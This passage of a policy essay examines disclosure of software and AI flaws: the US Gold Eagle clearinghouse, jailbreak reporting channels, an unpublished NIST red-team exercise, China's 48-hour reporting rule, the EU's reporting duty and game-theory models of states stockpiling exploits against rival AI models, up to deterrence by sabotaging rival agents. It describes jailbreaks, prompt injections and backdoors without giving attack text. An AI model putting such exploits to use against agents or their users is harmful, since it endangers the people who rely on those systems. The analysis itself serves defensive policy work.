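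The Treasury leads the project. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* names two other managers, the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data.

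#### Does it cover flaws in AI systems?

The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse mainly handles flaws that AI finds in other software. The order refers only to "software vulnerabilities" and doesn't mention flaws in models or their safeguards. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* likewise describes the clearinghouse as taking in third-party reports of vulnerabilities that AI has discovered.

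A bug in an agent's calendar tool would qualify, since that tool is ordinary software. EchoLeak might qualify too, because Microsoft catalogued it as a software vulnerability. A false story that gets a model to help with hacking probably wouldn't, and Gold Eagle's software for checking and sorting code flaws would be little help with it. Adding the words "and AI systems" to the order would have settled this. Without them, a civil servant who discovers a jailbreak has no obvious federal office to report it to, although CAISI would be a sensible choice.

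#### Could an agency use the reports for attack?

The order gives the clearinghouse only defensive tasks, but it doesn't prohibit agencies from using a reported flaw for spying before the maker repairs it. The Treasury had to consult the NSA when it set up the clearinghouse, and the Defense Department helps manage it, so people with offensive missions may be able to see at least some reports. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) noted that the launch announcement did not specify how long participants would hold findings or whether everyone downstream would receive all of them.

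The equities review is unlikely to fill this gap, because it treats a flaw as publicly known once the maker is aware of it. An agency could tell the maker everything about a flaw and still exploit it until it was repaired. That could take a long time, since only 18 per cent of the flaws Project Glasswing had disclosed by September had known patches.

There is no public evidence that any agency has used flaws reported to Gold Eagle for offence. But researchers may stop sending reports if they suspect it, and the clearinghouse would then lose more than the agency could gain. The simplest solution would be a published rule that no agency may use a reported flaw for offence unless it had already found the flaw independently.

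When someone reports a flaw that an agency has already found and kept secret, the agency learns that its secret is no longer safe. The government could compare incoming reports with its own stockpile to measure how often other people rediscover the flaws it keeps. This would be better evidence than either of the 2017 rediscovery studies offers. Officials could publish the yearly percentage without identifying any flaw. But someone would have to see both lists, so the government should give the job to a small group that takes no part in attacks.

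#### Why experts doubt it

Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could do real good by checking reports before they reach overworked maintainers and sending fixes to everyone affected. The government also knows things a volunteer programmer doesn't, such as which industries foreign spies are targeting. It could use this to tell a water company which of fifty patches to install first, or how to limit the danger from a machine that can't be patched.

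Much of the doubt concerns who is in charge. The Treasury has a role partly because big banks were among the first users of Mythos. But Moussouris says researchers trust CERT/CC and CISA after decades of working with them, and have no such relationship with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given the job before the administration cut the agency back. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* mentions, however, that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months.

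According to Moussouris, CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. Most researchers will also keep reporting flaws directly to the maker. The clearinghouse can prevent duplicate searches only among its own participants, and it overlaps with three recent private projects, from the Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, thinks the clearinghouse's checking of reports may already be less necessary, because companies have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

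The most serious objection is that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief. Someone who broke into VINCE might get hundreds of flaws at once, whereas Williams stole eight components. Officials told The Record in July that they were building a system to share reports without leaks. In November, *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a break-in at a Treasury bureau. The break-in shows that the department is a target, though it doesn't mean the hackers got near Gold Eagle, whose intake platform is at Carnegie Mellon.

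The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by storing the details of a flaw only until the maker confirms that it has them, then keeping just a short record of the product, the severity and the date. This would make it harder for analysts to spot duplicates, but would leave much less for a thief to steal.

Gold Eagle also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A senior White House official said in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

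### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

A researcher outside government may have nowhere to report a flaw in an AI product. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. It found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36 per cent). Only 48 companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

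Those policies accept some types of flaw far more often than others. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, was in scope 90 per cent of the time and prompt injection 71 per cent, but jailbreaking only 27 per cent. Companies are evidently more willing to accept reports of attacks that resemble conventional hacking. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 recorded AI incidents and found that most involved harmful or false content, which companies often exclude.

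The study gives a small data-analysis firm the same weight as OpenAI, so the 36 per cent without a reporting channel is a share of companies, not of AI use. Model providers were typically among the 46 companies that clearly stated which AI reports they would take. But 115 companies, typically makers of AI applications, had a channel that didn't mention AI. An agent usually consists of one company's model inside another company's product, so a researcher who finds a hidden instruction that works on a travel assistant may reach the model's developer but get no answer from the travel company, which controls what the assistant can do.

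Even the largest developers have patchy arrangements for receiving jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe them from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which measured the cost of jailbreaking leading models. The table compares the channels they discuss, along with CERT/CC.

| Channel | Who can use it for a jailbreak | Main limitation |
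|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | The finder needs the company's consent to tell anyone else |
| Anthropic's channel for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment, and only one kind of jailbreak |
| Google's feedback buttons | Any user | No way to describe the method, and no acknowledgement |
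| xAI's safety email address | Anyone | No assurance of an answer |
| CERT/CC | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Few analysts, and jailbreaks may not count as vulnerabilities |

The confidentiality agreements can last indefinitely. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, "even resolved ones". A company has good reason to keep a working method for making a chemical weapon from the public. But the agreements are unclear about whether a researcher can warn a government or another developer whose model has the same flaw, so they could prevent a state from learning about a dangerous jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose exceptions for both kinds of warning, and want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed.

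Other developers exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now part of SpaceX, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the warning without telling him, and one email doesn't prove a general practice. Still, a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether it is safe to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid replying because a record of the warning could later help someone sue them.

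Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong remedy for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work by people from different fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences need only a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both can be right, because a reporting channel helps a developer build such defences even if the underlying weakness takes years to fix.

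Anthropic set up its more open channel after the Fable 5 dispute. Researchers don't have to sign anything, and they can publish after agreeing on the timing and tell other affected developers. This suggests that a company can handle jailbreak reports without requiring researchers to stay silent permanently, although jailbreaks for weapons may need stricter terms than jailbreaks for hacking.

#### One report for many recipients

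*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to make reporting easier, compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and collectors of AI incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, used different categories and accepted different kinds of flaw. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous. A researcher with a jailbreak that worked on four companies' models might have to complete four unrelated forms, and recipients usually didn't pass reports on.

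FLARE-AI is a free tool that produces a single report of an AI flaw in a standard format. Users first choose the kind of flaw they have found, then see only the relevant questions, and only six fields are compulsory. They can send the report to several developers, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC, or download it and decide later. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and developed the tool with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others.

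A government agency could also use FLARE-AI to send a model flaw to CERT/CC, the organisation behind Gold Eagle's intake, even though the executive order doesn't mention such flaws. But a report emailed to eight recipients could be stolen from any of them. For a dangerous jailbreak, the sender should tell every affected developer that a flaw exists and give the working prompts only to staff who need them to fix it. FLARE-AI also can't make a company respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify all affected developers and governments at the same time, and publish how long each repair took.

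### The 139 findings that stayed unpublished

Governments sometimes test AI systems and then tell the public very little. In October 2024, NIST ran a two-day exercise with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where about 40 researchers attacked several AI products. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Some got the systems to help with cyberattacks or release personal data. The participants also reportedly found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use.

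NIST completed a report but never published it. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. In July 2025, the new administration's AI plan called for the same kind of testing.

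This is different from an agency keeping an exploit for its own use. Company representatives attended the exercise, so some developers could learn of the flaws directly, and nobody has alleged that an intelligence service used them. But everyone else went without the findings, including organisations that had downloaded Meta's Llama, one of the targets, to run themselves. Meta can improve the next version but can't repair copies already downloaded, so these organisations needed the findings to decide whether to add their own filters or switch models.

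The American equities process would not have prevented this outcome, because a decision to tell the maker about a flaw does not determine whether users are told. A state that wants its disclosures to protect people needs a second deadline, after which it publishes at least a summary unless a senior official explains in writing why it should not.

### Should anyone publish a flaw that nobody can fully repair?

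Publishing a software flaw after its repair gives attackers a method that no longer works on updated machines. With many AI flaws, the developer can block the reported wording but can't fix the underlying weakness, so a public description may teach attackers how to find other wordings that work. This objection to publishing is strongest for jailbreaks that unlock help with weapons, because the people at risk can't protect themselves by changing a setting and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

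Keeping a flaw secret also has drawbacks. A hospital that doesn't know its AI assistant can leak files has no reason to restrict it, and another developer may be about to release a product with the same weakness. Publicity also pressures a developer to fix the underlying flaw when it would otherwise keep blocking one wording of the attack at a time.

The balance can be put roughly into numbers. Suppose that publication multiplies the number of attacks by k and that people who read the warning prevent a share u of the harm. Total harm falls only if:

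k × (1 − u) < 1

If publishing the full method doubles the attacks, the warning has to prevent more than half of the harm to be justified. If it multiplies them by five, the warning has to prevent more than 80 per cent. A general notice that leaves out the method might increase attacks by only a tenth, so it would have to prevent just over 9 per cent. These figures are invented. The rule also treats all attacks as equally harmful, so it shouldn't be used for a flaw whose worst case is a mass-casualty weapon.

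For a prompt injection, u can be high, because an office that learns its agent can send files to strangers can require human approval the same afternoon without seeing the hidden paragraph. A government should therefore name the affected products and the settings that reduce the risk, even if no complete fix exists, and give the exact wording of the injection only to developers.

Ordinary users can do almost nothing about a jailbreak, so u depends mainly on whether other developers act. Those developers need to know the method, but they can receive it privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already have an agreement to share such information. Developers outside the forum, and people who run downloadable models, need another way to get it. The public can still learn how many serious jailbreaks testers reported, how severe they were and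 how long each developer took to respond, because none of this helps an attacker write a prompt.

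## China's 48-hour reporting rule and the rivalry between states

The British and American reporting channels are mostly voluntary, but China requires companies to tell the government about flaws in their products within 48 hours, usually before a fix exists. Critics fear that this supplies Chinese intelligence with exploits. If they are right, other governments have to decide what to do with the flaws they find while a rival collects as many as it can.

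### What the rule requires

China's industry ministry, its Ministry of Public Security and its internet regulator issued the rule in July 2021, and it took effect that September. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a company that supplies hardware or software must check a suspected flaw immediately, arrange a repair and report the flaw to the industry ministry's platform within two days. The report identifies the product and version and describes the flaw's technical characteristics and likely harm, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly 7,000 to 70,000 dollars.

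Lawyers disagree about whether the 48-hour reporting duty covers companies that merely run a product. Duan and Xie list only a duty for these operators to verify and repair flaws, but Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, includes them in the reporting duty. Regulators seemed to take a broad view in December 2021, when they suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for failing to tell the ministry about Log4Shell, a flaw the company had found in somebody else's software.

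The rule encourages independent researchers to report to the state but does not force them to. It does restrict what they may publish:

- They may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they assess it jointly with the maker and the authorities agree to release it.
- They must publish a remedy or precaution along with the flaw.
- They may not release tools made for exploiting it or exaggerate its danger.
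- During major national events, they need the public security ministry's approval to publish at all.
- They may not give undisclosed flaws to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

A Chinese researcher can therefore tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows but can't tell a foreign government or an American coordinator such as CERT/CC. A maker that does business in China then has two days to report the flaw to the ministry, so the state learns of it anyway.

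### Do the reports reach intelligence services?

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traces where the filings go. The rule requires the industry ministry to share them with the public security ministry and with CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. CNCERT passes data from its own vulnerability database to partner organisations. These include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and an army contractor linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

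The Ministry of State Security also has a supply of software flaws that doesn't depend on the 2021 rule. It runs a separate national database, CNNVD, which had 151 cybersecurity companies as supporting members in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership requirements that, to stay members, these companies must together employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Nobody outside has counted how many they actually submit. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found signs that CNNVD delayed publishing severe flaws while state hackers used them.

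There is less evidence that the 2021 rule itself led to more attacks. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called the rule a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso find this plausible but concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Other possible explanations for the increase are that the groups bought more exploits or that defenders got better at noticing them.

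CNCERT's database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial machinery a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. It now waits for a patch before publishing a flaw, so the drop suggests that many manufacturers were never told about the flaws. At least one foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported flaws in its own products to the ministry but received no reports from others in return.

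Cary and Del Rosso could not access the ministry's platform, which admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number. They established that companies' reports can reach state security, but not that any particular flaw was passed on this way and used in an attack. They also don't know how quickly CNCERT's partners receive a report, and one that arrives after the flaw is fixed is worth much less to a spy. The platform may also help defenders, because security companies that see a flaw early can learn to detect attacks before a patch exists.

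*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, is more definite and concludes that state security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* judges that the rule, together with state contests and contractors, likely sustains one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. The size of the reserve is a guess, but an intelligence service would need unusual restraint to receive a steady stream of unrepaired flaws and use none of them.

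### Does China's system cover flaws in AI?

The 2021 rule predates ChatGPT and does not mention AI models. It covers ordinary bugs in an agent's software, but whether it covers jailbreaks is as doubtful as it is under the American charter. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the definition used for the public CVE catalogue. A Chinese developer that wanted to avoid reporting a jailbreak could use the same argument.

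Still, the Chinese government evidently wants to collect AI flaws. In December 2025 a research institute under the industry ministry launched a vulnerability database for AI products, according to 智通財經 (2025), a financial news service. The institute will collect and verify flaws and press companies to fix them. In July 2026 CNNVD, the state security ministry's vulnerability database, started an alliance for governing AI vulnerabilities. Its members promise to follow common rules on finding, reporting and disclosing flaws, according to ITBear's *启明星辰成人工智能安全漏洞治理联盟首批成员 共筑AI安全生态* (2026), a promotional article about one of them. Neither announcement includes a 48-hour deadline for reporting jailbreaks.

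Chinese authorities already treat agents as a security problem. In March 2026 three of them issued warnings about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had become very popular in China. CNCERT called its default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). The public security ministry's centre warned about the many copies exposed to the internet (Zhao 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). The industry ministry published guidelines through its database for using the agent in offices and financial trading (Caixin 2026, *Tech Brief (March 12)*). On 2 April CNNVD reported a surge in AI-related flaws (Trivium China 2026, *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws*).

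The Chinese security firm 360 found and reported a zero-day in the agent OpenClaw, and OpenClaw's founder confirmed it, according to the OECD's *Critical AI System Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and Langflow Lead to Security Risks* (2026). The rule allows such a report if the founder counts as the product's maker. In 2017, 360's chief executive called software flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

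When foreign researchers report a flaw to a Chinese AI developer, the Chinese state may have it within two days. This complicates the advice to warn every affected developer at once. If a prompt injection works on both ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek, reporting it to DeepSeek could protect DeepSeek's users but also give Chinese intelligence a way to attack ChatGPT users. Researchers can reduce this risk by telling OpenAI first and giving DeepSeek the details once OpenAI has a filter in place.

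### Europe's 24-hour duty

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also required reporting since 11 September 2026. Its deadline is shorter than China's, but it covers far fewer flaws.

| | China's 2021 rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker must report | Any security flaw it learns of in its product | A flaw that attackers are already exploiting, or a severe security incident |
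| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours |
| Later reports on an exploited flaw | Not specified | A fuller one within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days of a remedy |
| Who receives it | Industry ministry, which passes it to public security and CNCERT | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Maximum company fine for failing to report | 500,000 yuan (about 70,000 dollars) | 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

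While the EU was negotiating the act in 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would give governments a running list of unrepaired flaws. They feared that thieves would target the list and intelligence services might use it, and asked for a ban on using reports for surveillance or attack. The final act doesn't explicitly include that ban, but it requires little technical detail in the first 24 hours and lets makers mark information as sensitive. The national team that receives a report normally forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but can delay this if spreading the details would be dangerous.

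The best protection is the narrow trigger, which covers only exploited flaws. At least one attacker already knows about each reported flaw, and the product's maker is presumably fixing it. A stockpile of such flaws would lose value quickly, although it could still be useful against organisations that are slow to patch. China's collection, by contrast, can include flaws that nobody else has found.

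Whether the European duty covers a hosted agent depends on how people access it. The act applies to hardware and software products, including any remote computing that a product needs to work and that its maker designed or commissioned. Claude Code is probably covered, because it runs on the user's computer and relies on Anthropic's servers. An agent that people use only through a website probably isn't. If a travel company sells an app built on another company's model, the app is covered but the model may not be.

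EchoLeak would not have triggered the duty, because Microsoft knew of no attacks that used it. Under a rule like China's, the government would have learned of it about four months before it was fixed. It is less clear whether the duty would have covered the story that fooled Claude Code. Attackers did use the story, but the act counts a flaw as exploited only if someone uses it in a system without the owner's permission, and these attackers were paying customers or at least account holders. The EU's separate AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which would cover some jailbreaks after they had done harm.

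### A game between two states

*Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes zero-days as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China. The decision rule derived from EternalBlue, however, treated the state as acting alone. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) modelled the choice between stockpiling and disclosing as a game between two hostile states that use the same software.

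In the paper's game, a state that finds a flaw can keep it or report it, and reporting it gets it repaired immediately for both sides. The state cannot tell whether its rival has found the flaw too. If only one state holds the flaw, it gains 100 points and its rival loses 100 (the paper uses 1 instead of 100). If both hold it, these amounts cancel out. As long as the flaw stays open, each state also loses c points from harm caused by criminals and other outsiders.

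Suppose the two states are equally skilled, with a 25% chance that only A finds the flaw, a 25% chance that only B does, and a 50% chance that both do. If c is 20, the average results are as follows, with A's points first.

| | B keeps | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | −20, −20 | 20, −30 |
| **A reports** | −30, 20 | 0, 0 |

If A keeps the flaw and B reports it, A gains only when it alone finds the flaw. A then gets 100 − 20 = 80 points, and since this happens a quarter of the time, it gains 20 on average. B loses 120 in that case, or 30 on average. A does better by keeping the flaw whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore keep it and lose 20 points each, when they would have lost nothing by both reporting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

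If c rises to 50 and both states keep their exploits, each loses 50. A state that reports while the other does not loses only 37.5, so each would rather report if it expects the other not to. The stable result is that one state reports and the other keeps its exploits. The outcome shifts to this once c passes a third of the advantage, or 33 points.

Unequal skill also affects whether a state reports. If A is three times as likely as B to find a flaw, B starts to report once c exceeds about 14 points. The weaker state gains less from secrecy because it is less likely to be the flaw's only holder. But Moore and colleagues note that a weak state's willingness to report may achieve little, because it finds few flaws.

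They also varied the chance of rediscovery. If r is the chance that the second state finds a flaw after the first has found it, their equations imply that two equally skilled states will both keep it as long as:

c ≤ 100 × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

When r is 10 per cent, close to Moore and colleagues' best estimate for Windows, both states keep the flaw until c reaches 82. That threshold falls to 33 when r is 50 per cent and to 11 when r is 80 per cent. If AI leads both states to the same flaws, they will have much less reason to stockpile.

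Even so, it is hard to reach a stable outcome in which both states report. If B always reports, A can keep a flaw at little risk, because B will get it repaired if B finds it too. Moore and colleagues found that mutual reporting is stable only when c is 100, the highest value they allow. Real harm can be higher. If c is 120, a state that keeps a flaw loses 20 points even when it is the only holder and its rival always reports, so both states do better by reporting. A government could reach this point by counting the harm to its hospitals and companies, harm that its intelligence service tends to ignore.

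The model leaves out allies, slow repairs and failed attacks. AI could also raise or lower its numbers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI may affect cyber conflict, some of which help attackers and some defenders.

### When each state uses its own AI

The two states in the original game depend on the same software. With AI, a rival may use different models. Suppose that companies in state A make a model that A's hospitals, banks and ministries use every day, while B mostly uses its own. An exploit against A's model is worth 100 points to B and costs A 100, but it is worth only 10 to A and costs B 10. An open flaw exposes A to 50 points of harm from others and B to five. If both states hold the exploit, each gains from its own use and loses from the other's. With the same chances of discovery as before, the results are:

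| Flaw in A's model | B keeps | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | −117.5, 62.5 | −10, −3.75 |
| **A reports** | −37.5, 23.75 | 0, 0 |

If a flaw is in a model made by a company in state A, A should report it and state B should keep it secret, regardless of what the other does. The roles are reversed for a flaw in B's model, so each state will report flaws in its own companies' models and keep secret those in its rival's. An American agency following this logic would tell Anthropic about flaws it finds in Claude but keep secret those it finds in DeepSeek.

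This is better than both states keeping every flaw secret, but both still lose. For every pair of flaws, one in each state's model, a state loses 37.5 points on its own model and gains 23.75 from its rival's, a net loss of 13.75. If both reported every flaw, neither would lose anything. This result assumes that an exploit harms its victims more than it helps the spy, which seems likely when criminals can use the same flaw.

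The split between "our" models and "theirs" is also less clean in practice. American companies may build products on a Chinese model, and a Chinese ministry's contractor may use an American one without saying so. An exploit that works on both countries' models puts both states back in the original game, with a high chance of rediscovery. An agency that finds an exploit against a rival's model should therefore test it on the models its own country uses before deciding to keep it. If it works on those too, the agency loses most of its reason to keep it.

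### Open-weight models

Users can download open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall or repair those copies. The developer can release a better version, but a hospital that has built an assistant on last year's model has to test the new one with its own tools and records before switching.

Jailbreaks of these models have little value as secrets. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove most of its safeguards, and no developer monitors its use, so a state gains almost nothing by hiding a prompt that bypasses them. Prompt injections and backdoors are more useful to a spy because they can work for years on copies that other people run.

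In the game, slow repair weakens the case for reporting. If two states use the same open-weight model, c is 50 and B keeps the flaws it finds, A would lose 37.5 points by reporting a flaw that is then completely repaired, and 50 by keeping it, so A would report. If only 30 per cent of copies get the repair and its release reveals the flaw to everyone, the unrepaired copies stay open to criminals and A's average loss from reporting rises to about 64. A would do better by reporting than by keeping the flaw only if at least two-thirds of copies were repaired as a result.

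A government can improve those odds by choosing whom to tell first. Many organisations rent open-weight models from cloud companies, which can put a filter in front of the model for all their customers at once or stop an agent from sending files without approval. The government could warn the largest hosts privately, give them time to act, and then publish advice on safer settings for everyone else. Chinese agencies have published similar advice on OpenClaw, although it concerned the software around the model.

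That software is easier to repair than the weights, but users still have to install the update, and attackers can exploit the flaw before they do. The OECD reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, within 20 hours of its disclosure. They used it to run their own code and steal data.

A state that discovers a backdoor in an open-weight model should be especially reluctant to keep it secret. A filter may not recognise the trigger, and whoever planted the backdoor already knows how to use it. The safest remedy is to stop using the model, but users won't know to do that unless somebody tells them.

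### Could anyone verify a promise to disclose?

In the AI version of the game, rival states would both gain if they agreed to report every flaw, but each could gain more by cheating. Moore and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with a treaty banning offensive cyber operations, which Russia proposed and the United States resisted. They thought compliance would be hard to verify, and that the United States might end up defending while Russia attacked.

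A state could prove when it reported a flaw by publishing a digital fingerprint of the report, which reveals nothing until the state releases the text. But it has no comparable way to prove that it isn't holding back other flaws. Arms inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but an agent exploit may be a paragraph in a text file. No intelligence service would let a rival search its computers, and a search could easily miss a copy.

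Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the example above, B gains 23.75 points by secretly keeping one flaw in A's model. If the agreement would otherwise cover another 20 pairs of flaws, but would end if B were caught, B risks losing 20 × 13.75 = 275 points. With a 9 per cent chance of getting caught, B's expected loss would be greater than its gain.

A state that hides an exploit is most likely to get caught when it uses it, because the developer of a hosted agent can search its logs. Leaks and defectors might reveal other exploits, as the Shadow Brokers revealed EternalBlue. A skilled foreign agency that claims to be studying a product would also look suspicious if independent researchers kept finding flaws in it and the agency had reported none of them. But the agency could reply, perhaps truthfully, that it was studying a different part of the product. An exploit that a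 state saves for a war and never uses would probably escape all these checks, as would one used against an open-weight model on the victim's own machines.

A narrower promise is more likely to work. States could agree to report flaws in agents that run hospitals or power grids, or jailbreaks that give ordinary users serious help with biological weapons. Here c may well exceed 100 for both sides, so each has reason to report even if it suspects the other of cheating. The United States and China could start with a channel that sends these reports directly to the affected developer, because Beijing's two-day rule would otherwise make American officials reluctant to share them. A promise covering all agent exploits would be much harder to get, particularly from a state that hopes to use some of them to disable a rival's AI in a crisis.

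## Keeping exploits to deter or stop a dangerous AI

One argument for keeping exploits against AI agents, besides their use in spying, is that a government may need them to stop a dangerous AI. If an AI were doing serious damage and its developer could not or would not stop it, a government that had reported every flaw it knew might have no way to intervene. An exploit kept for this purpose could go unused for ten years and still prove to be the most valuable one in the stockpile. In one version of the argument, rival states might deter each other from building a dangerous AI by threatening to disable it. In another, a government faces an emergency and has to stop an AI that nobody controls.

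### Rivals that can break each other's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of deterrence by sabotage. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had one to itself might develop new weapons so fast that even nuclear arsenals no longer protected its rivals, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. States therefore have reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whichever outcome they expect, and if every state knows this, each should hold back from the riskiest kinds of development. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

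Sabotage could start with spying and hidden interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may drift into relying on such sabotage by default. It cites precedents such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's.

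Exploits matter at the lower end of this ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues mention zero-days as a way to spy on AI projects, but these are flaws in ordinary software. A state trying to ruin a rival's training run can attack the cooling, power supply or training software without needing a flaw in the AI itself. An agent exploit would be more useful against what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research and design their own successors. If thousands of agents are running a rival's experiments, a hidden instruction that makes them waste time would slow the work that MAIM is meant to deter.

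### Does a secret exploit deter anyone?

Unlike a missile, an exploit may stop working once the enemy has seen it. If state A shows state B the paragraph of text that halts B's agents, B's developers will block it, but if A tells nobody about the exploit, it can't deter B.

A state can partly escape this problem by relying on its reputation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published in the magazine that Hendrycks edits, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that ambiguity can help deter rivals. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. A government could likewise make it known that it can get into a rival's AI projects without revealing any of its exploits.

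A state's ability to find exploits is the deterrent, and it survives the disclosure of any particular exploit. The state still needs something ready to use, since a rival's project might advance faster than the state's hackers could find a new flaw. This supports keeping a few recent exploits against a rival's systems, but does little to justify keeping flaws secret in products that the state's own citizens use.

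Even those few will soon become less useful, because a rival can use AI to search its own systems for them. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) argues that Mythos calls all earlier thinking about cyber deterrence into question, and cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match the model within six to 18 months. But the rival also has to fix the flaws it finds, and as of April 2026 software makers had patched fewer than one per cent of those Mythos had found.

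The threatening state must also be able to see what its rival is doing. The critic Jason Ross Arnold warns that states cannot observe each other's AI development well and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worry that bad intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and agreed limits would reduce the dangers. The race does create the fear, but a stock of ready exploits makes it easy to act on that fear in the first hours of a false alarm.

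Credibility is a separate difficulty. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope. David Abecassis makes a similar criticism. Suppose that W is what a state gains by reaching superintelligence, s is the chance that sabotage stops it, and K is what sabotage costs it beyond the loss of the project. The state will carry on if:

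(1 − s) × W > s × K

If K is zero, even a 99 per cent chance of sabotage is no deterrent. If s is 80 per cent, K has to be more than a quarter of W for sabotage to deter. An exploit that halts a rival's agents until someone repairs the software leaves the model and the data centre intact, so K is small. Destroying the data centre would make K much larger, but it would also be an act of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research, and it may choose less provocative methods. If it continues despite small attacks and refuses to negotiate, other states learn something about its intentions. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that sabotage could slow a rival down, but weaker grounds for thinking that it would deter a determined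 one.

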